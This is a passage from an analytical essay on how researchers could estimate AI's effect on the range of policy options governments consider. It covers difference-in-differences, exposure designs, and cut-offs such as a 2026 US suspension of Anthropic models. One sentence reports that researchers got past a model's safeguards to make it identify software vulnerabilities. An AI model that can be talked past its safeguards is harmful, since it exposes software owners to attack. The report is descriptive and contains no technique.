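*Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) estimates the national effect without a stand-in. In its introductory example, a national increase in government spending raises spending in Virginia more than in Wisconsin, by a known amount. If spending and output in Virginia then rise relative to Wisconsin's in the expected proportions, researchers have evidence that a national increase has just happened and of how large it was. With data on enough states and years, they can reconstruct a history of these increases and compare it with national output to estimate their total effect.

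For this to work, researchers must know how exposure differs between the states. A few common causes must account for most of the movement the states share, and those causes must be unrelated to one another. The shocks also have to recur, because each one adds only a little information about the total.

Matthes and colleagues applied the method to US military spending from 1967 to 2006. An earlier comparison of states had found that an extra dollar of spending in a state raised its output by $1.43. For the country as a whole, Matthes and colleagues' central estimate was 91 cents. In their simplified model, the national effect is smaller because higher spending leads the central bank to raise interest rates in every state, including those that received none of the money. The comparison between states leaves out this common effect and so overstates the total, the reverse of the 40-option example.

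The national estimate was also imprecise, with a 90% range from 46 cents to $1.41. The researchers had started from an estimate of 80 cents taken from earlier work, with a range of 38 cents to $1.55, so four decades of data on the states changed it only a little. They estimated the effect of stock market wealth on jobs and wages much more precisely, using quarterly figures from more than 2,500 places.

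To apply the method to AI, researchers would look for times when heavily reliant countries lost options compared with lightly reliant ones, in proportion to their reliance. Those times would show when worldwide reliance changed, and researchers could then check what happened to the average number of options. In the 40-option example, the average government would go from 19.5 options to 21 if every country's reliance fell by 0.1, and to 18 if it rose by 0.1. Over a long series of such rises and falls, researchers could separate the effect of AI from the effects of recessions and other causes that did not rise and fall with reliance.

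So far, governments' use of AI has mostly gone up. Matthes and colleagues describe their method as suited to recurring shocks rather than one-off events such as the fall in housing wealth during the global financial crisis. They suggest that researchers might learn about a one-off event from smaller, recurring events of the same kind. For AI, these might be outages or price rises that affect many countries at once. But researchers can learn little from an afternoon's outage about what a government would do after years without AI.

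Studying more countries would not make up for the lack of rises and falls. Ablay, Xu and Wang (2026), in *When Does N Buy Precision?*, study how firms respond to shocks that hit the whole economy, such as a change in interest rates. They note that panels with period effects identify how responses differ between units, but not the level of the response. A shock common to all firms also happens only once per period, however many firms researchers observe. With one widely used method, even estimates of how later responses differ become more precise only with more periods, and halving the error takes about four times as many. Researchers estimating the common effect of a worldwide rise in AI use therefore have only one event to study, whether they observe 20 governments or 200.

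### When one teenager quits

Social media researchers have a similar dispute, in which the gap is between the effect of one person quitting and the effect of everyone quitting. The mental health of American teenagers has worsened since 2012, and some researchers blame much of this on the mass adoption of social media. Critics reply that people who quit in experiments feel only slightly better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2025) compared people who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about two people in a hundred. For Instagram the figure was 0.041.

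Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, answers that most such trials measure the wrong thing for this dispute. A teenager who quits while her friends stay is still surrounded by people who use social media. (Most of the trials also recruit adults, and they study quitting for a few weeks where the dispute is about joining and staying for years.) He defines two effects, each averaged over everyone in the population:

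- The local-intervention effect is a person's outcome if she alone is encouraged to quit, minus her outcome if nobody is.
- The global-intervention effect is her outcome if everyone is encouraged to quit, including her, minus her outcome if nobody is.

His example is a cramped, badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. If one smoker quits, she still breathes her neighbors' smoke, so her risk of lung cancer falls by less than it would if everyone quit.

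The 40-option example has both effects. In a world of 200 countries that all have a reliance of 0.7, a single country that gives up AI regains the 3.5 options it lost through its own reliance and almost nothing else, because the world average barely changes. If all 200 countries give up AI, each regains 10.5 options.

Felton describes several ways in which other people's use of social media can affect someone who has quit, and these suggest further reasons why R might matter. A teenager who quits may still see posts on her friends' phones, much as a ministry without AI would still read reports that other governments wrote with it. If her friends have stopped meeting in person, quitting leaves her alone. Similarly, a government that gave up AI might find that its neighbours had planned joint projects assuming it had the same tools. Institutions also adapt. News outlets may publish more negative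 stories because those spread further online, and she reads the same news as everyone else. In the same way, universities might stop teaching forms of policy analysis that officials no longer do themselves. Some adaptations would help, as when public pressure leads companies to remove harmful content.

To capture more of these effects, Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, and suggests also using them to study widespread access to generative AI. He cites a recent social media trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani as suggestive evidence that larger interventions have larger effects per person. In that trial, however, only about a third of the other group members deactivated their accounts. Such trials also work best when the influence doesn't spread beyond the group. Regions could serve as the groups if governments mostly copied their neighbours, but no region is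 large enough if the effect depends on whether a rival supplier exists anywhere in the world.

Making a trial too small to affect anyone outside it doesn't help measure the total effect, though it might avoid the problem in the steel towns example, where the company's influence leaked into the control group. Albrecht explains why, drawing on work by Robert Minton and Casey Mulligan. Someone who stands up at a concert sees better than the person behind, but if everyone stands up, nobody sees better.

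The same holds in the 40-option example. Suppose half the world's countries rely on AI completely and half not at all, so that R is 0.5. The reliant countries consider 20 options and the others 25. Comparing them gives a loss of five, but the reliant countries have actually lost ten. If the other half also relied on AI completely, every country would have lost 15. If only one country in 200 relied on AI, the comparison would still give five, and that country's actual loss would be barely more than five. The comparison would then be almost exactly right for that country, but the loss if every country adopted AI would still be 15.

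### Small differences and hidden effects

Governments can lose many options to AI without the heaviest users being visibly worse off than the lightest, so a small difference between them doesn't show that the total effect is small. If a country's own reliance removed at most half an option instead of five, the four groups would consider 22.8, 22.7, 22.6 and 22.5 options. Hardly anyone would notice such differences, yet the average government would have lost 7.35 options.

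A small difference is still evidence about how AI might be narrowing choice. If governments drop policies for fear of losing their AI service, a government that uses AI for everything should drop more of them than one that uses it only for taking minutes. If the damage comes from lost staff and skill, it should be worst in the ministries that replaced the most people. A slope near zero among countries whose reliance differed widely would count against both explanations, but it would be only weak evidence against the idea that rival suppliers and foreign examples have disappeared for everyone. The objection is therefore sound only where there is good reason to think AI affects a government mainly through that government's own use of it.

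The opposite error is to assume that a large common loss exists just because a comparison could miss it. The figures of 21, 20, 19 and 18 are consistent with a common loss of seven options, but they are equally consistent with other explanations.

| Options considered in a world without AI | Average effect of own reliance | Effect of the world's reliance | Average now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −3.5 | −7 | 19.5 |
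| 23 | −3.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
| 16 | −3.5 | +7 | 19.5 |

All three worlds have the same slope and the same four figures today. In the second world, the researchers' estimate of 3.5 lost options is correct. In the third, the average government has 3.5 more options than it would have had without AI, even though countries that rely on AI more have fewer options than countries that rely on it less.

Real estimates of how Chinese imports affected American jobs, reviewed by Albrecht, have differed by this much. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared regions that faced more import competition with those that faced less, and their scaled-up estimate was a loss of about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007. Later economists used models of the whole economy to estimate the missing intercept. One team put the loss at 2.2 million jobs, because a shrinking industrial centre also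 makes nearby firms less productive. Another team allowed for changes in how many people wanted to work and found that employment had risen by about 1.5 million. Comparing regions can't settle which is right. The missing intercept may also be small, as in Wolf's near-zero result for the stimulus cheques.

Moll doubts that the problem has a general solution and expects the answer to depend on the application. In the 40-option example, a government can consider between zero and 40 options. The average today is 19.5, so AI can have removed at most 20.5 options on average and can have added at most 19.5. A claim that AI has removed 10.5 needs evidence for the seven that the comparison doesn't show. For example, officials in several countries, including some that use little AI, might remember dropping the same policy after the last alternative supplier closed.

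## Using the differences in reliance that remain

Governments that all rely on AI may rely on it to different degrees. One finance ministry may use it to draft letters while another uses it to estimate the cost of every tax reform, and they may have bought their systems from different companies in different years. Researchers can still compare governments with different exposure, meaning how heavily each relies on AI. In the 40-option example, such comparisons correctly showed that a government loses five options by relying completely on AI, but they missed the options it lost because other governments relied on AI too. Even the five-option loss would be hard to estimate for real governments.

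### A minimum wage for every state

Economists have long studied policies that reach everybody at once. When the US federal minimum wage rose in 1990, it rose in every state, so there was no unaffected state to use as a comparison. But the rise mattered more in states where many teenagers earned less than the new minimum. David Card therefore related the change in each state's teenage employment to the share of its teenagers who had been earning below that level. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, cite Card's study as an example of a comparison based on degrees of exposure.

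Researchers could measure a ministry's exposure to AI as the share of its policy papers that start with a request to an AI system. They could then compare this share with the change in the number of options the ministry considers, to see whether that number falls steadily as use grows or only past some threshold. But heavy users differ from light users in other ways. A ministry might turn to AI because it is losing its economists, and that loss would lead it to consider fewer options whether or not AI had any effect.

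Ordinary difference-in-differences assumes that all the governments would have changed by the same amount without AI. Comparing governments with different degrees of exposure usually requires a stronger assumption, which Callaway and colleagues call strong parallel trends. Under this assumption, the more exposed governments would have responded as the less exposed ones did if their exposure had been equally low.

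A small government can be a bad guide to how a large one would have fared with less AI. Suppose, leaving aside the effect of the world's reliance, that a small government with a reliance of 0.4 loses four options because it has few experts who could question the system's suggestions. A large government with a reliance of 0.8 also loses four. Neither would have lost any without AI, so the ordinary assumption holds. But the large government has more experts and would have lost only two options at 0.4, so its extra reliance removed two more. Comparing the two governments would miss this effect, because both lost four options.

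The usual check of whether the groups moved together in earlier years would not help much here. Every government had zero exposure before AI, so those years can show how governments change without AI but not how they respond to a given amount of it.

Callaway and colleagues also reanalysed a 1983 reform in which this mattered. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, stopped subsidising hospitals' labour costs but went on subsidising their buildings and equipment. Hospitals were exposed in proportion to their share of Medicare patients, and about 15% of them, such as children's hospitals, were not exposed at all. Callaway and colleagues found that the reform raised the ratio of capital to labour by about 18%, with nearly all of the response at low levels of exposure. Over most of the range, more exposure went with a slightly lower ratio, which made them doubt either strong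 parallel trends or the simple economic model behind the original study, or both.

Without the unexposed hospitals, researchers could have compared only moderate with heavy exposure, and might have concluded that the reform had no effect or the opposite effect. If governments likewise lose most of their options when they first start to rely on AI, comparing governments with reliance between 0.4 and 1.0 would miss most of that loss.

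### A television channel that reached every region

*Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers* (De Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2025) works out what researchers can still learn when every unit is treated. If some units have an exposure very close to zero, researchers can use them as a control group, but the estimates are less precise. In simulated data where the true effect was 1.67, the estimates had a standard error of 1.23 with 100 units and 0.54 with 500. There are only about 200 countries, and few of them may have close to zero reliance on the shared AI systems.

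If no unit's exposure is close to zero, researchers need a further assumption. They can assume a particular form for how the effect varies with exposure, which gives a single estimate, or assume only a limit on the effect's size, which gives a range. In 1996 NTV, the only national television channel in Russia that the government did not control, expanded its coverage to between 28% and 91% of the population, depending on the region. Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that going from no access to full access raised the vote for one opposition party by 6.65 percentage points. De Chaisemartin and colleagues found evidence against the assumptions behind this estimate. When they assumed a more flexible form for the effect, their estimates were much less precise and sometimes very different. To get a range, they assumed only that, among regions with the same level of access, full access would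 change the vote by an average of no more than 13 points in either direction. The effect could then be anywhere from a fall of 2.88 points to a rise of 9.99, even before allowing for sampling error, so the data could not rule out that NTV had no effect.

The same reasoning applies to the four groups in the 40-option example, which lost 9, 10, 11 and 12 options. Suppose researchers assume that a government that relies completely on AI loses between zero and ten options as a result. The least reliant group, with a reliance of 0.4, then lost between zero and four of its nine options through its own reliance, and the other five to nine through background change. Subtracting this background change from the average loss of 10.5 leaves between 1.5 and 5.5 options that the average government lost through its own reliance. The true figure is 3.5. If the least reliant group had a reliance of 0.1, the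 range would be one option wide instead of four.

The range is correct for the effect of a government's own reliance, but this method, like the panel regression, treats the seven options lost through worldwide reliance as background change.

### The last government to adopt

Governments that end up equally reliant may have started in different years. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) describes three regions that adopt a policy in the second, third and fourth periods. In the second period, researchers can compare the first adopter with the other two regions. In the third, only one region remains as a control, and in the fourth there is none, so they cannot estimate the effect in that period. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects*, estimate effects only up to the last period in which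 some group is still untreated. Callaway (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, advises against including periods after every unit has adopted.

Suppose the three regions are the only governments in the world, follow the 40-option formula, and each go from no reliance to complete reliance in a single step.

| Period | Governments relying on AI | Options they consider | Options the others consider | Loss the comparison shows | Their actual loss |
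|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 30 | – | – |
| 2 | A | 21.7 | 26.7 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 3 | A and B | 18.3 | 23.3 | 5 | 11.7 |
| 4 | A, B and C | 15 | – | No estimate | 15 |

The actual loss nearly doubles between the second period and the fourth, but the comparison shows a constant loss of five and then nothing.

Researchers could try to continue by using early adopters as controls for late ones. Standard panel regressions do this automatically, and *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) explains why the literature calls such comparisons "forbidden". Suppose A's officials are gradually losing their skills, so that in the year C adopts AI, A loses three more options and C loses two. C's change minus A's change is −2 − (−3) = +1, so AI seems to have given C an extra option.

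Late adopters may also change before they adopt. A government that plans to sign with an AI provider next year might already shelve a bill that the provider dislikes, or stop hiring economists whose work it expects AI to do. The method assumes that no such anticipation occurs, an assumption that Roth and colleagues call "often hidden". If it does occur, the measured effect would be too small, as in the steel towns.

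These designs are best at finding effects that appear soon after adoption, such as a policy option that vanishes from briefing papers within months, but they are worse at finding a slow loss of skill. Suppose a ministry hires fewer economists after adopting AI, and the harm appears only ten years later. If every other government has adopted AI within five years, no control group will be left by then. Late adopters may also be poorer or more cautious than early ones, and either difference could affect how many policies they consider.

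### Setswana and English

AI models perform worse in languages with little text online, so a government that works in such a language may rely on AI less for reasons unrelated to its policies. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, looked for this effect in whole populations. Their data covered 147 countries and territories and came from AI User Share, Microsoft's estimate of the proportion of working-age people who use AI.

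In 2025 the share averaged 9.9% in countries whose main language has very little text online ("low-resource" countries) and 21.3% in the others. Most of this gap disappeared when Misra and colleagues adjusted for income, electricity, internet access and age. The remaining gap was 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the share in the low-resource countries, with a 95% range from 0.4 to 3.8. Weighting the other countries to resemble the low-resource ones reduced the comparison group's effective sample size to about 21 countries. The researchers found no significant change in the gap between 2024 and 2025, though they note that one year is a short time.

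To study policy space, researchers could check whether governments in the low-resource countries had lost fewer options. If governments' reliance differed by 0.021, equivalent to those 2.1 points, the difference in the 40-option example would be only about a tenth of one option. The low-resource countries also tend to be poorer, and poor governments have less policy space for many reasons, such as the conditions that lenders set.

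AI User Share is a poor proxy for a government's reliance on AI. A student who wants help with an essay and an official who asks for a list of housing policies each count as one user. Misra and colleagues classify Botswana, where most people speak Setswana, as a low-resource country, but its government works largely in English, the language with the most text online. In another country, low literacy may keep most people from using AI while every official writes good French. A government could also ban AI from its ministries while the public uses it freely, or rely on it for legislation because it has so few lawyers. Records of what officials ask AI systems, and at what stage of their work, would be much closer to what researchers need.

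### Offices in the same country

Suppose one regional housing office asks an AI system for options before its officials draw up their own list, and another office in the same country asks only afterwards. The two offices share laws, an economy and usually a language, so if the first came to consider fewer options than the second, asking the AI system first would be a plausible reason. Researchers could read both offices' papers to see which options had gone missing.

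Researchers comparing two offices that rely on AI to different degrees would have to find out why the offices differ. A manager who turns to AI first may be short of staff or less interested in unusual ideas. Both offices also read guidance from the same ministry, which may have used AI to write it. And if the national government avoids a policy for fear of losing its AI service, that decision affects both offices, so comparing them would not reveal its effect.

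By the time anyone starts such a study, some officials in both offices will probably already be using AI. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* briefly considers this case. If a group is already partly treated at the start, only groups whose share of treated members stays constant can serve as controls, and there may not be any. If the share of officials using AI stayed at exactly 30% for three years in one office while it rose everywhere else, that office would probably be unusual in other ways.

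Differences in model version might be more useful. When a supplier releases a new model, some offices switch at once and others keep the old one for months. Offices don't control the release date, but they may choose when to switch, and the more security-minded ones may wait. If a form of rent control disappeared from the memos of offices that switched, and from the other offices' memos only when they switched too, the new model would be the likely cause. This would be good evidence that a model can narrow what officials consider. But the comparison would not reveal an option that both versions omit.

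### One country without AI

A single country that refused AI altogether would not solve the problem, because it would still lose options through the world's reliance. Suppose that each of the four groups is one country, and add a fifth with a reliance of zero. The world's average reliance falls from 0.7 to 0.56, so every country, including the one that abstains, loses 5.6 options through the world's reliance.

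| Own reliance (r) | Lost through own reliance | Lost through the world's reliance | Options considered (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 24.4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 5.6 | 22.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5.6 | 21.4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 5.6 | 19.4 |

The four users consider 20.9 options on average, 3.5 fewer than the abstainer, but they have actually lost 9.1. Standard difference-in-differences assumes that one country's outcome does not depend on whether other countries are treated, and an abstainer among AI users breaks that assumption.

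The abstainer would still be useful. From the four users alone, assuming nothing except that each government has between zero and ten options, researchers could conclude only that a government's own reliance had reduced its options by between 1.5 and 5.5 on average. The abstainer would let them measure the effect of going from no reliance to 0.4 directly, provided that it would otherwise have changed in the same way as the others. That assumption may be unrealistic. A country with no AI in government when nearly everyone else has it might be under sanctions, at war, or too poor to have reliable electricity, and each of these would limit its policies in a different way.

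Synthetic control, a method for studying a single affected country, has the same weakness. Researchers combine several unaffected countries, called donors, into a weighted average that closely followed the affected country before the event. They then treat any later gap between the two as the event's effect. The donors have to be unaffected because anything the event does to them becomes part of the estimated counterfactual.

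Suppose researchers in the original world of four users want to estimate how many options the country with a reliance of 1.0 has lost because of AI. That country considers 18 options, and the other three, weighted equally, average 20, so the method gives a loss of two, when the true loss is 12. Other weights could raise the estimate to three at most, because the weights are positive and add up to one, and no donor considers more than 21 options. If the abstainer joined this world and researchers used it as the only donor, the estimate would be five, compared with a true loss of 10.6.

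### An American half and a Chinese half

Governments might also rely on different suppliers. Suppose half of them relied on American AI companies and half on Chinese ones. Those relying on American companies might avoid taxing American technology companies, while the others might avoid restricting Chinese telecoms equipment. Comparing the two groups could reveal such differences even if every government relied on AI to the same degree.

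Comparing which options each half considers, as well as how many, would help. Suppose, in a new version of the example, that all governments started with the same 30 options. AI from either country removes the same six, American AI removes three more, and Chinese AI removes two different ones. The American half then considers 21 options and the Chinese half 22. Researchers who counted options would find a difference of one. If they compared the lists, they would find the five options that only one half had lost, but they would still miss the six that both had lost. Shared losses could easily be the larger part of the narrowing. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, a Chinese model's responses were about as similar to an American model's as to those of another Chinese model.

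It is also not certain that AI caused the five. Governments choose AI suppliers partly for the same reasons they choose allies. A country that buys Chinese AI may also owe money to Chinese banks and sell most of its copper to China, and any of these could explain why it does not restrict Chinese telecoms equipment. Records from before AI would show whether it already allowed the equipment. But they would not be enough to separate the effect of AI from that of trade if the country's trade with China grew in the same years as its use of Chinese AI.

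Having 100 countries in each half would help less than it seems to. Roth and colleagues note that the usual methods of calculating uncertainty require many independent groups, both treated and untreated. If a trade war affects every country on one side, those 100 countries are closer to one observation than to 100. Countries that switched from one side's AI to the other's would be better evidence, especially if they had no political reason to switch. For example, a government might move from an American supplier to a Chinese one because the new service was cheaper, while keeping its alliances as they were. If it soon afterwards proposed a tax on American technology companies that it had shelved for years, fear of the old supplier would be a reasonable explanation for the delay.

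## Learning from times when access is withdrawn

Governments sometimes lose access to an AI system they already use. If a finance ministry's list of possible tax reforms grew while its system was off and shrank once the system came back, AI would be a likely reason for the shorter list. Researchers could make this comparison within a single government, which makes it attractive when every government relies on AI.

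A study of this kind has a withdrawal design. Researchers observe an outcome while people have access to something, again after they lose it, and ideally a third time after they get it back. The third observation helps rule out coincidences. For example, the ministry might have lost its AI system in the same month that it gained a minister who wanted bolder reforms. Her arrival could explain why the list grew, but not why it shrank when the system returned, unless she left at about the same time.

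The return of access also helps researchers account for slow trends. Suppose tighter budgets remove one option a month from the ministry's list, and losing access to AI adds four.

| Month | AI system | Options if the system had stayed on | Options considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Off | 19 | 23 |
| 3 | On | 18 | 18 |

The list of policy options grows by three when the AI system is withdrawn and shrinks by five when it returns. Budget cuts also remove one option a month, so the first figure understates the system's effect by one and the second overstates it by one. Averaging them gives the true effect, four, but only if the trend is steady and the observations are evenly spaced.

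A worldwide withdrawal could even reveal a common effect. In the 40-option example, suppose every government lost all its AI at once and immediately regained the options that AI had cost it. The four groups of countries would go from 21, 20, 19 and 18 options to 30 each, then return to their earlier numbers when AI came back. A before-and-after comparison would show an average gain of 10.5 options, equal to the whole loss. The return of access would partly substitute for a control group, because few other causes would start and stop on the same two dates.

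Real governments, though, would be unlikely to regain every option as soon as they lost access to AI. For example, if rival suppliers had closed for lack of customers, a month without AI would not bring them back.

### Nineteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners, who used it to defend software against attack. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic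 Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities.

For anyone studying policy space, the wording of the order mattered more than the reason for it. If Americans had kept the models while everyone else lost them, researchers could have compared officials in Washington with officials in Ottawa or London before, during and after the suspension. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, and that comparison became impossible. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to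 Anthropic's top models*, explains that enforcing a nationality rule was impractical on a cloud service that many customers share.

Access differed slightly between countries near the end. On 26 June the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations, and Anthropic restored their access while its foreign partners were still waiting. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July. The difference lasted a few days at most and involved organizations that worked on cyber defence, so it is of little use for studying housing or tax policy.

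### 297 developers

Software developers leave better public records than ministries do. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, developers propose changes as pull requests, and a project accepts a change by merging it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line naming the model it used. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used these lines to study what happened to developers who lost access to Fable 5.

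Hua found 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still available, and never named Fable 5. Hua checked whether each pull request was merged within seven days.

Fable 5's name appeared on 82.3% of the 297 developers' pull requests before the suspension, 0.9% during it and 26.9% in the two weeks after access returned. The share of pull requests that got merged hardly changed. Relative to the control group, it was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

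Hua got that figure by comparing the suspension with the periods before and after it and averaging the two differences, as in the table of the ministry's tax reforms. The comparison periods were unequal, three days before and two weeks after, so averaging would not have exactly cancelled out a steady trend. Allowing for such a trend changed the estimate only slightly, to 1.6 points.

Hua also compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable 5 came out. The developers had no access to the model in either period, so the gap between the two groups should have stayed the same. It changed by 2.6 points, with a range from −6.2 to 1.1. That is compatible with no change, but it is larger than the estimated effect of Fable 5, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

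The merge rate also had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 existed, the 297 developers got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, the developers had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves. Hua therefore also checked the share merged within an hour, which started at around 75%, and found no change there either.

The share of government bills that become law would be a poor measure of policy space. A cabinet with a solid majority passes nearly everything it proposes, with or without AI, and the measure misses policies that are dropped before they become bills. The earliest lists of options that officials draw up would be a better record.

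### A close substitute

Developers who lost Fable 5 could still use other AI models. During the suspension, 74.6% of the 297 developers' pull requests named Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua wanted to know whether that gap mattered for real work, and the suspension was well suited to that question. But the study compares two models from one supplier, and a developer who switches between them depends on AI as much as before.

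In the 40-option example, a government that made the same switch would keep the same reliance, r. If all the others switched too, the world's average, R, would also stay the same, and the average government would still consider 19.5 options. In the example, a researcher would therefore find no change in June 2026, even though AI had removed 10.5 options. The two models might also leave out the same housing policy, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors.

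Hua's method would have missed any effect of the suspension that all users shared. Many Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8 at once, and this crowding could have made Opus 4.8 slower or tightened its usage limits for the control group too. Hua's model includes a period effect for each day, which removes such shared changes. That suits Hua's purpose, because crowding has nothing to do with which model is better. But a study of how much governments depend on a shared supply would need to count crowding as part of the effect.

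The developers used Fable 5 less after regaining access than they had before losing it, so the last period was a weaker test than the first. Price may explain the drop, because most subscription plans required separate usage credits for Fable 5 after 7 July. Some developers may also have found that Opus 4.8 met their needs.

Governments might be even slower to return. After a cut-off, a ministry might keep its own analysts on the work because it no longer trusted the supplier. If its list of policy options had grown during the cut-off, the list might not shrink when service resumed. Researchers who expected it to shrink could wrongly conclude that the cut-off had not caused the growth. They would need to check whether officials had started using the system again, not just whether it was available.

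### Italy in 2023

An earlier ban did affect countries differently. In 2023 Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks, while people in the rest of Europe kept it. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), cited by Hua, compared GitHub developers in Italy with those in other European countries and found no change in the overall output of experienced developers. Their study comes closer than Hua's to measuring dependence, because it compares having a chatbot with not having one.

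However, the ban came only a few months after ChatGPT's release. Experienced developers had worked without it the previous autumn and could do so again, and no ministry had yet let its economists go because a chatbot could do their work. The finding is therefore evidence about people who had barely started to rely on AI, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from a government that had relied on it for ten years.

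Repeating the Italian ban now would also be a weaker test. Someone who lost one chatbot in 2026 could open another within minutes, and a developer could run an open-weight model at home. To study dependence on AI in general, researchers would need every supplier to become unavailable at once. A data protection authority probably wouldn't order that, but a war or the failure of an undersea cable might cause it.

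Even a fully effective ban in one country would restore only the options lost through that country's own reliance on AI. Italy's ban had a comparison group, but it didn't stop use anywhere else. The June 2026 suspension did reach everyone, though a close substitute was still available.

### Joining and quitting

Withdrawing AI also differs from never having adopted it. Felton draws this distinction for social media with two imaginary trials. In one, researchers take teenagers who have never used social media and encourage some to join. In the other, they take teenagers who have used it daily for two years and ask some to stop. Felton imagines a girl who started young and got into the habit of comparing herself with others. Three weeks without social media may do little to break that habit, so the benefit of quitting could be much smaller than the harm of joining.

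A trial of quitting social media and a trial of joining it cannot use the same teenagers, because the first needs daily users and the second needs people who have never used it. Once every government has adopted AI, researchers will have many opportunities to study what happens when governments stop using it, but none to study what happens when they first adopt it.

With governments, an outage can make AI seem to have widened the range of options when the range has actually narrowed. Suppose a ministry considered 30 tax reforms before it adopted AI. Over the next ten years it stopped replacing its economists, and it now considers 25. When the system goes down for a month, the few remaining economists can work out the effects of only 18.

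| | Options considered |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 |
| After ten years with AI | 25 |
| During the cut-off | 18 |
| After access returns | 25 |

With AI, the ministry has five fewer options than it had before adopting it. Researchers who saw only the last three rows would conclude that AI adds seven options, because the list shrinks when AI is withdrawn and recovers when it returns, as a withdrawal design requires. That seven-option difference is real and should matter to a minister deciding whether to cancel the contract, but it measures how badly the ministry would cope without AI now, which depends on what it has given up since adopting AI.

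Lasting withdrawals would be more informative if the ministry used the time to rebuild. After two years it might have hired new economists, and its list might return to 30. But a government that wanted its staff back would probably be changing much else too. The early response could also mislead in the other direction. Felton notes that the benefits of quitting may fade as people get used to it, and a ministry that called an emergency meeting of its officials might produce an unusually long list but be unable to keep producing lists that long.

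Nineteen days is a short time in policymaking. Many governments set their budgets once a year, and a tax reform can take more than a year to go from a first memo to a bill. Officials who expected their system back within weeks might wait for it. A change would be easiest to find in urgent memos, such as a response to a sudden rise in rents. If a kind of rent control that had disappeared from several ministries' memos reappeared while access was withdrawn, then disappeared again once AI returned, that would be good evidence that the system had been narrowing officials' choices. Finding no change would be weak evidence against narrowing, because officials who had read the same five suggestions for years might repeat them from memory.

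A delayed release comes closer to showing what happens when organizations start using a shared AI system. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners that the US government had approved, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, a newsletter on British dependence on foreign technology. The next issue, *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026), reported that Washington lifted the limits after twelve days. Researchers could in principle have compared organizations that got the models early with those that got them later. But both groups already used earlier models, so the comparison would have shown the effect of an upgrade rather than of starting to use the system.

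Fear is even harder to study by withdrawing AI. A government that has lost its service still depends on it and wants it back, so it may become more careful about offending the supplier or the supplier's government. During the same cut-off, the ministry might think of a sixth housing policy because no system had given it a list of five, and shelve a tax on technology companies because it hoped to regain access. Its number of options would not change, so a researcher who only counted them would miss both effects.

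### Britain asks for an exemption

A cut-off can still show what a country loses without AI and what governments do once they fear losing it. Britain is the best-documented case so far. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that within days of the June order, Downing Street officials were lobbying the White House to exempt British users. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain's access had been withdrawn "not by us, but by a decision taken in another country". The request failed. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) cites a source close to President Trump who told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption.

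City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that American officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than to exempt Britain. They lifted the restrictions for everyone two weeks later. If Britain had received an exemption that Anthropic could enforce, researchers could have compared a country that had the models with similar countries that didn't.

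Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and called for his country to diversify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). At the G7 summit, leaders discussed a scheme to give allied countries or companies access to the best American models as "trusted partners", according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*.

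These reactions show that governments valued access, but none of them shows a government giving up a policy. A government can plead for access and still pass whatever laws it likes.

### What a cut-off would cost

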